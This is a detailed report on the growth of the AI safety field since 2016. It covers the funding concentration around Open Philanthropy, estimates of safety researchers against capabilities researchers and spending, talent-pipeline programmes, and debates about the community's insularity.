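According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers agreed that MIRI's mathematical research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI only $500,000 that year. Despite their different views of the problem, it valued MIRI's early statement of the alignment problem and its part in bringing new researchers into the field, and its 2017 grant to MIRI was worth $1.25 million a year.

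Benjamin Ross Hoffman thought that the OpenAI grant could influence the field even without affecting OpenAI's budget. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI gained recognition as a safety organisation, and that the size of the grant made the other groups Open Philanthropy supported look less important. Outsiders could not check his interpretation of motives, but his size comparison is consistent with Open Philanthropy's own figures for 2017.

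Open Philanthropy has given several answers to the concern about concentration. It compared the weight it gives to individuals with the practice of hedge funds and venture capital firms, where strategy can also change when the leaders' views change. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that far too little work was being done and that other funders would not make the same grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* still makes a version of this argument, saying that an area with virtually no funding can be very promising as well as very uncertain. The foundation also said in 2017 that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget. It said that OpenAI had plenty of other money, but that this was less true of the other AI risk groups it had funded so far.

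A lack of other donors explains the concentration of funding better than any attempt to keep them out. 80,000 Hours observed that for some years no new donor had appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Depending on one funder was still risky, and the dependence was greatest among university groups and non-profits, since DeepMind and, for the most part, OpenAI could pay for their own safety teams.

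Later events show how a change of mind at Open Philanthropy could affect funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the foundation's technical grants mainly by title and found that, excluding evaluations and benchmarks, they fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. Evaluations made up about two-thirds of the 2024 technical grants. Titles are a crude guide and a few large grants can move such totals, but misclassification can't easily explain a drop this large. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, a final "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, enough to run it for roughly a year.

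### Spending since 2020

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $80 million to AI safety, including $46 million from Open Philanthropy. "An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation" estimates that safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, cost another $32 million a year. This estimate was made by multiplying guessed team sizes by salaries and overheads, much as Farquhar's was, and the true figure could be from $19 million to $54 million.

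Donations then grew much faster. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) listed about $400 million in public grants from its AI fund and a more general fund for global catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million. Including smaller funders, donations totaled roughly $550 million, excluding companies' spending on their own safety teams. The total is approximate because some money passes through more than one fund and some funders publish no accounts. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines about two dozen sources of grant records, fills such gaps with best guesses. On these figures, donations in 2025 were about 60 times what Farquhar had expected the field to spend from all sources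 in 2017, and Coefficient Giving still provided nearly three-quarters of the money.

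## How safety compared with capabilities in people and money

In a 2022 thread, Benjamin Todd compared about 100 technical AI safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, or more than 1,000 for each safety researcher. McAleese quoted the capabilities figure in his own count that year but thought it was far too high, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers.

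The comparison is usually given as the number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher in the same year. In 2020, there were probably between 60 and 100 technical safety researchers. Estimates of the number of people working on capabilities range from under 5,000 to over 100,000, so the ratio depends mostly on who is counted as a capabilities researcher.

### Who counts as a capabilities researcher

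McAleese gave no number for his narrow group, and the nearest substitute is the research staff of the leading laboratories. In December 2017 DeepMind had about 700 employees, about 400 of them with PhDs. Google AI, Google's own research division, had about 2,000 researchers at around that time. DeepMind's PhDs and Google AI's researchers together come to about 2,400 people, not counting Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Chinese companies or any university. Some of them worked on applications, and a few worked on safety.

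Conference attendance covers more employers. About 8,500 people went to NeurIPS in 2018 and about 4,000 to ICML. Many went to both, some were not researchers, and many researchers went to neither. From these attendance and staff figures, a participant in an online discussion suggested that there were 10,000 capabilities researchers in 2018, and would have been surprised only by a careful count below 1,000 or above 100,000. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, attendance at nine conferences almost doubled in 2020 because most of the major ones had moved online, so attendance is not a reliable measure of the field's growth up to 2020.

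Element AI, a software company in Montreal, published a yearly report on AI talent, and its figures differ widely because they describe different groups:

- In 2018 it found 22,064 people with PhDs who could work on AI research and applications, as reported in BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*.
- In 2019 Element AI (2019) put the number of self-identified AI specialists at 36,524.
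- The 2019 report also counted 22,400 people who had written a paper for one of 21 AI conferences in 2018, according to VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019).
- In 2020 it found 477,956 people working in the AI industry, BetaKit (2020) reported, but only 1% of them in research. That is about 4,800 people.

The thirteenfold increase in the count between the last two editions overstates the industry's growth because Element AI changed its method. Element AI (2020) explained that it had added machine-learning engineers, data architects and other technical roles to its count, and had switched from conferences to online preprints to measure research.

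The figure of 4,800 is probably too low for research in companies. It relies on how people describe their jobs on social media, and the 1% behind it is rounded, so the number could be anywhere from 2,400 to 7,200. The same report found only 1,600 researchers in the United States, fewer than Google AI alone had employed worldwide two years earlier. Job titles may be part of the reason. OpenAI, for example, called many of its researchers "technical staff", and a survey could easily have counted them as engineers.

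The largest estimates include universities. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He left out companies but noted that they published about a tenth as many papers as academics did. AI Index figures for China, the European Union and the United States agree with this. They imply that the three produced about 67,000 peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019, about 6,800 of them with company involvement. Adding a tenth to Leech's range for companies gives 92,000 to 113,000 people, close to Todd's figure.

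However, paper counts are a poor guide to how many people work on AI in companies. *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) compared publications and job advertisements at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. From 2013 to 2019, the five companies published AI papers at a roughly constant rate, while their advertisements for researchers with machine-learning skills increased more than sevenfold. Each paper may have taken more work, or the companies may have kept more of their results private. Either way, companies that publish a tenth of the papers could employ well over a tenth of the people in the field.

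### The ratio in 2020

The table uses safety headcounts of 50, the Vox figure that people kept quoting for 2020, and 100, the top of the range for technical researchers that year.

| Who counts as working on capabilities | Number | For each safety researcher, if there were 50 | For each safety researcher, if there were 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in research jobs in the AI industry, 2020 | 4,800 | 96 | 48 |
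| Authors at 21 AI conferences, 2018 | 22,400 | 448 | 224 |
| Academics and others working on AI, about 2020 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Sources available in 2020 could support a ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers of either about 50 to one or about 2,000 to one. The choice of safety headcount changes the ratio by a factor of two, and the choice of capabilities headcount changes it by a factor of about 21.

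The industry figure is the most useful for judging whether safety research could keep up with the people building the most advanced systems, although it leaves out university researchers who also advanced the field. The number of conference authors is more useful for recruitment, because these people had shown they could do publishable research. Recruiting fewer than one in 200 of them would have doubled the safety field of 2020. The figure of 100,000 shows how society as a whole divided its AI researchers, but it is a poor measure of the race between safety and capabilities because most of these people were not trying to build more general or more powerful systems. For example, if another 10,000 academics began using standard methods to read medical scans, the ratio would worsen but the danger from advanced AI would hardly change.

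All three rows also count adjacent work, such as robustness research, as capabilities work. ETO's broad content-based test classed about 2% of AI articles as safety research. Even against a very large literature, that would give a ratio of roughly 50 to one, measured in articles rather than people.

### Why start-up investment is a poor comparison

The money figures have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that investors made equity deals worth about $5 billion with AI start-ups in 2016, about 760 times the $6.56 million that Farquhar estimated for AI safety that year.

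In an equity deal, an investor buys part of a company. The company can spend the money on salespeople, offices or advertising as well as research, and may take years to spend it. The $5 billion figure comes from CB Insights, a company that tracks private investment. Its list had over 550 start-ups with AI as a core part of their products, which ranged from stopping cyberattacks to searching a database of wines by image. Many of these start-ups applied methods that others had invented.

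The figure also omits most of the organisations that did invent them, because it does not cover research inside Google or Facebook, grants to universities, or government laboratories. Actual capabilities spending could therefore have been higher or lower than the figure. AI Impacts had not checked whether the data were complete.

Start-up investment is better evidence of how much investors expected from AI. According to CB Insights, it grew more than eightfold between 2012 and 2016, or nearly 70% a year (AI Impacts gives around 50%, which would be right for five years of growth rather than four). The World Economic Forum's *AI funding grew 592% in four years* (2019) reports that start-ups raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2019, more than in the whole of 2016. The AI Index (2021) found that private investment grew again in 2020, despite the pandemic.

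Government grants are a closer match for university research. The US National Science Foundation expected to spend $194.9 million in 2016 on its Information and Intelligent Systems division, which covers AI, how people use computers, and information management. If a third of that went to the AI programme, as an older estimate assumed, the programme had about $65 million, roughly 53 times Farquhar's figure of $1.22 million for technical safety research at universities. The true ratio must have been higher, since many other governments and agencies paid for AI research.

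### What DeepMind and OpenAI spent

Laboratory budgets are the best available comparison, because the laboratories existed to do research and had to file accounts. DeepMind reported administrative expenses of £54 million for 2015, £164 million for 2016, £334 million for 2017, £568 million for 2018, £717 million for 2019 and £780 million for 2020.

These sums covered almost everything the company did. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) reports that the 2016 costs included £104.7 million for staff and related expenses and a £41.1 million management fee for such things as buildings and computer systems. DeepMind's income is less informative, since all of its revenue that year came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2019 a related Google company waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed it.

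OpenAI was much smaller. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show expenses of $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. The non-profit's expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its work into a new company, so later filings do not show what the laboratory spent.

The table compares DeepMind's figures with the safety totals, all in millions of dollars. It converts DeepMind's figures at $1.31 to the pound, the rate Quartz used.

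| Year | DeepMind | OpenAI | AI safety, whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 215 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 438 | 28.7 | 9.1 (forecast) |
| 2018 | 744 | 51.5 | – |
| 2019 | 939 | – | – |
| 2020 | 1,022 | – | 20–50 |

In 2016 DeepMind alone spent about 33 times as much as the whole safety field. The ratio based on start-up investment is more than 20 times as high. Including research at Facebook, Microsoft and the rest of Google would raise the DeepMind ratio by an unknown amount. There is also some overlap between the two sides, because DeepMind's accounts include its own safety team.

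The accounts also help check Farquhar's assumption that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, so it spent about $216,000 per employee. DeepMind spent about $625,000 in 2017 for each of its 700 employees. Farquhar's figure was reasonable for OpenAI but probably too low for DeepMind, even if DeepMind's safety team used less computing than its average team.

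Spending on computing can also make the ratio of safety to capabilities funding change differently from the ratio of researchers. Wages made up 59% of OpenAI's expenses in 2016 but only 26% in 2018, because wages fell slightly between 2017 and 2018 while total expenses rose by four-fifths. Much of the added spending probably went to computing. If capabilities teams used most of it, each safety researcher was working with a shrinking share of the money, which a count of researchers would not show.

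### Safety staff inside the laboratories

At DeepMind, safety researchers probably made up between 1% and 3% of the research staff. Farquhar reported three or four of them at the end of 2016, and McAleese's straight-line model estimates ten for 2017. Those figures are about 1% to 2.5% of the 400 employees with PhDs that DeepMind had in late 2017. By late 2020 DeepMind had about 1,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, and the model estimates that 16 were safety researchers. If the proportion of employees with PhDs had not changed, safety researchers made up about 3% of them. But the model's figure for 2016 was twice what Farquhar had heard, and if its 2020 figure was too high by the same factor, the share had barely changed.

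OpenAI started at a similar level, with the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 safety researchers among its 52 employees, or 1% to 3%. It then seems to have given safety a larger share than DeepMind did. The model estimates that OpenAI had about seven safety researchers in 2018 and DeepMind had 12, though DeepMind was spending 14 times as much. OpenAI's seven would have used about 4% of its budget at $300,000 each, and DeepMind's 12 would have used about 1% of its budget at $600,000 each. Both shares depend on modelled headcounts, and OpenAI's share could easily be half or double the true figure.

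Some people did both kinds of work, so even better records would not fully settle the comparison. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was OpenAI's research director in 2018, so he was also responsible for research that made models more capable. He could count as one safety researcher, half of one or none. In a laboratory with seven safety researchers, a few such decisions would change the total by about a third.

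Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had the same difficulty separating safety from capabilities research when they studied a later period in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, and they accept that there is no clear boundary between the two. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, including 31 on improving human feedback, 19 on mechanistic interpretability and ten on robustness. Human feedback can serve both safety and capabilities, and counting those 31 papers as capabilities research would reduce the number of safety papers by 39%.

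They did not count the companies' other papers, so their figures don't show what share of company papers were about safety. They also could not see unpublished work. A company may hold back a safety result because it would help competitors build better models or help attackers defeat a safeguard, or because nobody wanted to spend time writing it up. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies withhold safety research more often than capabilities research, so including unpublished work could raise or lower safety's share.

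### Did the ratio improve?

The number of technical safety researchers grew faster than the number of authors at the 21 AI conferences. The conferences had about 16,500 authors in 2015 and 22,400 in 2018, an increase of 36%. Technical safety researchers went from between 15 and 30 at the end of 2016 to between 45 and 65 at the end of 2018. Even if the conferences had no more authors in 2016 than in 2015, there were at least 550 authors for each safety researcher in 2016, compared with between about 340 and 500 in 2018. Both ratios rely on informal counts of safety researchers.

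Element AI presumably recalculated its figures for earlier years when it expanded from the three conferences in its first report to 21. Otherwise, the added conferences would have produced a far larger increase than the 19% it reported for 2017 to 2018.

The improvement probably continued to 2020, though this is less certain. Page and Heston found that the number of researchers with machine-learning skills at the five large technology companies grew by 27% in the year to June 2020. Four years at that rate would multiply a workforce by 2.6. The number of technical safety staff grew by a factor of between two and almost seven from 2016 to 2020, and a factor of three or four is more likely than either extreme. The number of AI preprints grew faster than either group, by 45% a year, from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, according to AI Index. Much of that growth could come from researchers writing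 more papers or posting more of them online.

The safety field grew faster than the conferences in percentage terms, but it started from so few people that the gap in numbers widened. The conferences gained about 5,900 authors in three years, while the safety field gained between 15 and 50 technical researchers in two. Per year, the conferences gained between about 80 and 260 authors for each technical researcher the safety field gained.

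The evidence does not show whether safety spending grew faster or slower than capabilities spending between 2016 and 2020. DeepMind's spending grew by a factor of 4.8, and safety spending by a factor of between three and almost eight. DeepMind therefore spent 33 times as much as the safety field in 2016 and between 20 and 51 times as much in 2020.

The figures for later years are clearer. DeepMind spent £1,391 million in 2023, or about $1.8 billion at the same exchange rate. The main donors and the companies' safety teams together spent about $112 million on safety that year, so DeepMind's budget was about 16 times as large, half the ratio of 2016. Safety donations alone reached about $550 million in 2025. If DeepMind's expenses kept growing at their 2023 rate of 38% a year, they would have been about six times that amount in 2025. This extrapolation from one company understates the gap between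 capabilities and safety spending, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others were also training very expensive models by then, and DeepMind accounted for a smaller share of frontier spending than it had in 2016.

McAleese's 2025 count of about 600 technical safety researchers is roughly one for every 170 of the 100,000 people in Todd's figure, which was three years old by then. Conference papers allow a more recent comparison, with both sides counted in the same year. In 2020, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 140 other papers for each one on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026, before that year's NeurIPS, the ratio was 11 to 1.

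## How people entered the field

Technical AI safety gained 30 to 85 researchers between the end of 2016 and the end of 2020, or about 8 to 21 a year. The field had no standard course of study. A typical newcomer first heard the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, then learned the machine learning, mathematics or policy needed to work on it, did a first research project with an experienced supervisor, and looked for a paid job. People in the field call these stages the talent pipeline. The table lists the main programmes by the stage they focused on.

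| Programme | Main stage | Intake |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours advising | Hearing of the problem and choosing a career | 217 people in 2018, across all causes |
| MIRI's workshops and summer fellows | Training | – |
| AI Safety Camp | First supervised research | About 20 planned for 2018 |
| AI Safety Research Program | First supervised research | 20 in 2019 |
| CHAI internships | First supervised research | – |
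| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Doctoral research | 7 in 2018, 10 in 2020 |
| FHI Research Scholars Programme | Paid research post | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund grants | Paid independent research | – |

### Hearing of the problem

Many people reached AI safety through effective altruism rather than through computer science. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 29 leaders in the movement described how they first came across its ideas. Eight mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, who writes about poverty and animal welfare, and six mentioned LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Only one mentioned MIRI and one Bostrom. These leaders worked on many causes, so technical researchers may have entered the field differently. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent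 researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field.

Career advice became a large source of recruits during these years. A quarter of the people who got involved in effective altruism in 2018 had first heard of it from 80,000 Hours, up from 9% in 2016. People already interested could also follow the subject more easily from 2018, when the first alignment newsletter and podcast started, according to Timelines Wiki.

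80,000 Hours also advised people individually, but could not meet demand. About 3,800 people joined its waiting list in 2018, and over 1,000 were still waiting in December. 80,000 Hours estimated that a tenth of those who signed up were especially promising, such as computer science graduates of a leading university who had read about AI safety and wanted help switching into a relevant graduate programme. That would be about 380 people, more than the 217 it advised that year.

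80,000 Hours measured its results by giving each career change it had helped to cause a score of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. A successful move into one of its recommended careers usually earned 10, and a larger shift into a more senior position earned 100. In 2018 it recorded 38 changes worth 10 points and ten worth 100. One of its examples was a Harvard law student who had planned to work in corporate law and donate part of the salary. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

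Over its whole history, 80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million and earned about 6,000 points for career changes, or roughly $53,000 per 100 points. (Its own figure of $45,000 does not match those totals.) The $53,000 is cheap if each 100 points represents a year or more of extra skilled work, as 80,000 Hours believed. But it awarded the points itself, they cover biosecurity and other causes as well as AI, and each score depends on a guess about what the person would have done without advice. In 2018 it also downgraded seven earlier career changes and recorded four in which it thought it had done harm.

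### Training and a first research project

MIRI trained people for its own kind of mathematical research. It ran a summer fellows programme lasting a few weeks with the Center for Applied Rationality, and from 2018 the two organisations also held short workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. MIRI used these events partly to look for staff. Outsiders can learn little about what its recruits went on to do there, because MIRI began keeping most of its research private in 2018.

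AI Safety Camp was open to people with no connection to an institution. *AI Safety Research Camp*, the organisers' original proposal, describes about 20 researchers working in teams of three to five, each with a more experienced adviser. The teams would choose projects in machine learning, strategy, human values or agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent reasons and acts). Volunteers in several countries organised the event over video calls. They intended the April 2018 meeting in Gran Canaria as a small trial before a full camp that summer.

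Six of the camp's alumni later worked at Apollo Research, a safety non-profit, and two of them co-founded it. Projects that began at the camp later received $613,000 in grants. The organisers collected these figures while raising money, and some participants would probably have entered the field anyway. A list of jobs is also a poor measure of success when people disagree about which jobs are good. Some alumni took jobs at OpenAI, and two of the organisers later said they considered such jobs harmful on balance.

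The AI Safety Research Program (AISRP) ran a similar scheme from October 2019 to March 2020. Applicants had to write a research proposal, and the organisers accepted 20 of the 44 people who completed the process. That is a high acceptance rate for a research programme, but the proposal requirement had probably discouraged less serious candidates.

CHAI's interns spent several months on a project with one of the centre's researchers. This gave them closer supervision than a camp could, but CHAI could take only as many interns as it had researchers with time to supervise them.

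### Fellowships and grants

The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning interested in the long-term effects of AI. The ten fellowships awarded in 2020 averaged $230,000 each over up to five years. The fellows were already strong students at leading universities, so the money probably influenced what they worked on more than whether they became researchers.

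FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, paid people early in their careers to spend about two years exploring important research questions. It also took people interested in fields other than AI, including a former doctor working on biological risks whom 80,000 Hours had advised.

Other newcomers worked independently on grants, many from the Long-Term Future Fund, which began making grants more regularly in 2018. A grant could pay for several months of study or research without requiring the recipient to join an institution. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a later forum post, criticises this arrangement, arguing that people are more productive in a team and that experienced engineers at technology companies would join a safety organisation but would not risk working alone.

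### Money, people or supervisors

People in the field disagreed about what was holding it back. If it lacked money, someone who cared about AI risk might do more good by earning a high salary and donating part of it. If it lacked researchers, that person should retrain as one. But if it lacked supervisors, more beginners would mostly lengthen the queue for supervised places.

80,000 Hours surveyed effective altruism organisations several times. The first survey, *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), asked 16 organisations in August 2016 about their hiring needs and whether a lack of people or of funding limited them more. A year later, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) collected answers from 38 people, mainly staff at 17 organisations. The 2018 survey had 37 respondents and repeated most of the questions.

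| Question | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a lack of suitable people hold you back? (average, 0–4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| How much does a lack of money hold you back? (average, 0–4) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Payment that would make up for losing a recent junior hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| The same for a senior hire (median) | $1 million | $3 million |

These answers suggest that the main shortage was people. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million, which would fund a company researcher for about eight years at Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 a year.

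The respondents also wanted people quickly. 80,000 Hours asked how many years later two equally good people could arrive and still be worth as much as the last good hire. If the answer is X years, the yearly discount rate r satisfies

(1 + r)^X = 2.

The median answer was two years, which gives a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, a researcher who starts work in five years, after a doctorate, is worth less than a fifth of one who starts today. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on this figure, because the question was confusing and some respondents had not wanted a second person with the same skills.

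It had similar doubts about the payments for losing a hire. The respondents answered quickly, may have remembered the previous year's high figures, and did not consider what else their employees could have done. They were also valuing people they had already found and trained, who were worth more to them than an unknown applicant. Answers to a separate question in 2017 showed a much smaller gap between the value of people and money. On average, respondents thought they could do 48% more good with twice the talent pool and 36% more with twice the funding.

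The surveys are even weaker evidence about AI safety in particular. Only five of the 37 people in the 2018 survey were listed under AI Impacts, CHAI, DeepMind, MIRI or OpenAI, though staff at FHI and Open Philanthropy also worked on AI. Eleven respondents said their own organisation would need more machine-learning expertise, while 20 said it would need more operations staff, who run hiring, offices and budgets.

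The 80,000 Hours survey may have understated how short money was, because it covered organisations with full-time staff and so missed projects that had failed to raise money. In FLI's 2018 grant round, 181 teams applied and ten won funding, which suggests that there were many such projects but does not show how many were good. Even among established organisations, the score for lack of money rose in 2018.

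The best evidence for a shortage of supervisors is 80,000 Hours' AI safety group. It had about 400 members in 2020, almost all of them junior, when the whole field had 60 to 100 technical researchers. If half of those researchers had each supervised one newcomer, only 30 to 50 newcomers would have had a supervisor. Not every member of the group wanted a research career, but with this many members, the field was not short of interested beginners.

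80,000 Hours accepted much of this. In 2018 it acknowledged that it appealed mostly to people under 30, although senior people were often needed more. One respondent to that year's survey asked for senior figures to mentor junior people. In April 2019 it added a note to the surveys saying that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was more useful to discuss the specific skills each problem required.

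The shortage of supervisors also explains why organisations with money and many applicants still said they lacked people. They wanted researchers who could work without much guidance, but most applicants needed guidance that nobody had time to give. More money would have helped independent researchers and new groups, but it could not quickly produce experienced safety researchers in such a young field. It could have attracted senior scientists from elsewhere, but the surveys did not cover this.

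The shortage of mentors lasted well beyond 2020. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and found a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* found the same in 2026, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It adds that the shortage makes organisations extremely selective, which keeps promising candidates out.

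### The supply of capabilities researchers

Capabilities research could draw on a much larger education system. About a fifth of new computer science doctorates in the United States, several hundred a year, were in AI and machine learning. The AI Index's 2021 report found that 65% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019, up from 44% in 2010. By comparison, the Open Philanthropy fellowship had added 25 doctoral students in three years.

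A few of those graduates worked on safety. Most of the graduates had spent years with a supervisor in an established subject, so a company could give them useful work at once. But a new safety researcher with the same degree often had to learn a different set of problems from web posts and a handful of papers.

AI professors were also leaving North American universities for companies, 42 of them in 2018 and 33 in 2019, according to the AI Index. Each departure could mean several fewer future doctorates at a university, so capabilities research had a shortage of supervisors too. But companies doing this research could train people themselves. Google's AI laboratory, Google Brain, started a one-year residency in 2016 whose first class had over two dozen people, more than AI Safety Camp planned to take two years later.

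Companies offered pay and computing power that universities could not match. According to Transformer, an average computer science doctoral student now receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Computing power became a reason to leave universities only gradually. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, training a language model took a handful of graphics processors, which an academic could afford. By 2025, training a leading model took over 100,000.

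### Safety staff who changed employers

Safety researchers also moved into companies. Jan Leike left FHI for DeepMind in 2016, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, joined DeepMind the same year. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at FHI, went to OpenAI in 2018. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind after finishing his doctorate at CHAI in 2020. These moves put safety researchers closer to the most capable systems but left non-profits and universities with fewer people who could train beginners.

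Michael Page left a legal career to manage staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, advised OpenAI on policy, and by early 2019 was a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The largest group of departures came at the end of the period. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and others left around the same time, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

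McAleese's straight-line model gives OpenAI about 13 safety researchers in 2020, so losing even four or five would have removed about a third of them. The people who left for Anthropic had also worked on capabilities. Brown was the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Amodei had directed OpenAI's research. Their departure therefore created both a new employer for safety researchers and a new competitor in building large models.

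### Ahmed and colleagues on how the community formed

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this route into the field as outsiders in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They used qualitative methods to examine how people form an "epistemic community", a group that shares both moral aims and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

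Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about doing the most good, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. At a technology company, the student builds language models and reads forum posts about making them safer. Eventually the student realises the same community is influencing how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

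Ahmed and colleagues argue that the four activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon makes a safety career look urgent, and career advice then brings in people who write on the forums and produce research and more forecasts. Prizes draw attention to the questions that the community's donors consider important. The AI Alignment Prize began near the end of 2017, but much of the money they discuss came from the FTX Future Fund in 2022, so their study describes 2016 to 2020 less directly than later years.

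They worry that the community may be judging its own claims while its members take those claims into companies and governments. Ahmed has since gone further, arguing in *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, that the field sustains itself by continually renewing a sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China.

The 80,000 Hours surveys offer some support for the concern about insularity. In 2018, 18 of 27 leaders rated the Long-Term Future Fund the most cost-effective of four funds, and only one chose the global development fund. In a 2017 survey of 1,450 people in the wider movement, 41% had named poverty as their top priority. 80,000 Hours considered several explanations, including that the leaders had spent longer with the arguments, or that they had followed intellectual fashion and hired people who agreed with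 them.

80,000 Hours then tested whether its choice of respondents had produced the result. It gave each organisation one vote and added answers from 11 people who worked on poverty or animal welfare. The leaders' preference weakened slightly but remained. 80,000 Hours recognised that the leaders' agreement did not show they were right. People inside the movement had therefore raised this problem several years before Ahmed and colleagues published.

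Others defend close ties as a way to work quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research noted that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. These are good reasons for a small group to rely on personal contacts, but doing so does not help capable strangers enter the field. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, concludes that speed will not be enough if the field cannot earn outsiders' trust.

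Readers can also accept the account of how the community formed and still think its central worry is sound, because how an idea spreads does not determine whether it is true. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, traces the fear of machines escaping human control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Career advice and prizes affected how many people took up that fear, but they did not create it.

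A better test of insularity is whether outsiders check the field's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to 28%. One person coded the papers, and there was no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which might have done no better. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations at some length.

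### Larger fellowships after 2020

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes newer programmes, such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and finds that about a fifth had done more than one, perhaps in some cases because they had not yet found a job. *Where do MATS alumni go?* finds that between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort had worked at an AI safety organisation, but it covers only 106 people and warns that alumni who stayed involved were more likely to take part. Few courses have estimated how many people work in AI safety because of them. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, found that 123 graduates of its 2022 alignment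 course, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety in 2024, up from 18 when the course began. It estimated that only 20 of them would not have been doing so without the course. Supervision and jobs are still scarce compared with the number of trainees. Organisers expect research fellowships to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in a single year, while McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the field.

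## What university centres contributed

AI safety lacked experienced supervisors, and most researchers learn to supervise at universities. A university can award doctorates, offer permanent posts, receive public research money and give a new subject credibility with other academics. Non-profit institutes and company laboratories can do few of these things. An academic centre, as a group inside a university, can use these powers but rarely controls them, because faculties and departments approve its appointments and the university awards its degrees.

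These were the main centres between 2016 and 2020. The sizes come from different years and don't all count the same kinds of staff.

| Centre | Opened | Largest known safety-related grant up to 2020 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila, Montreal | 1993 | $2.4 million over four years | – |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 2005 | £13.3 million | About 40 staff at its peak |
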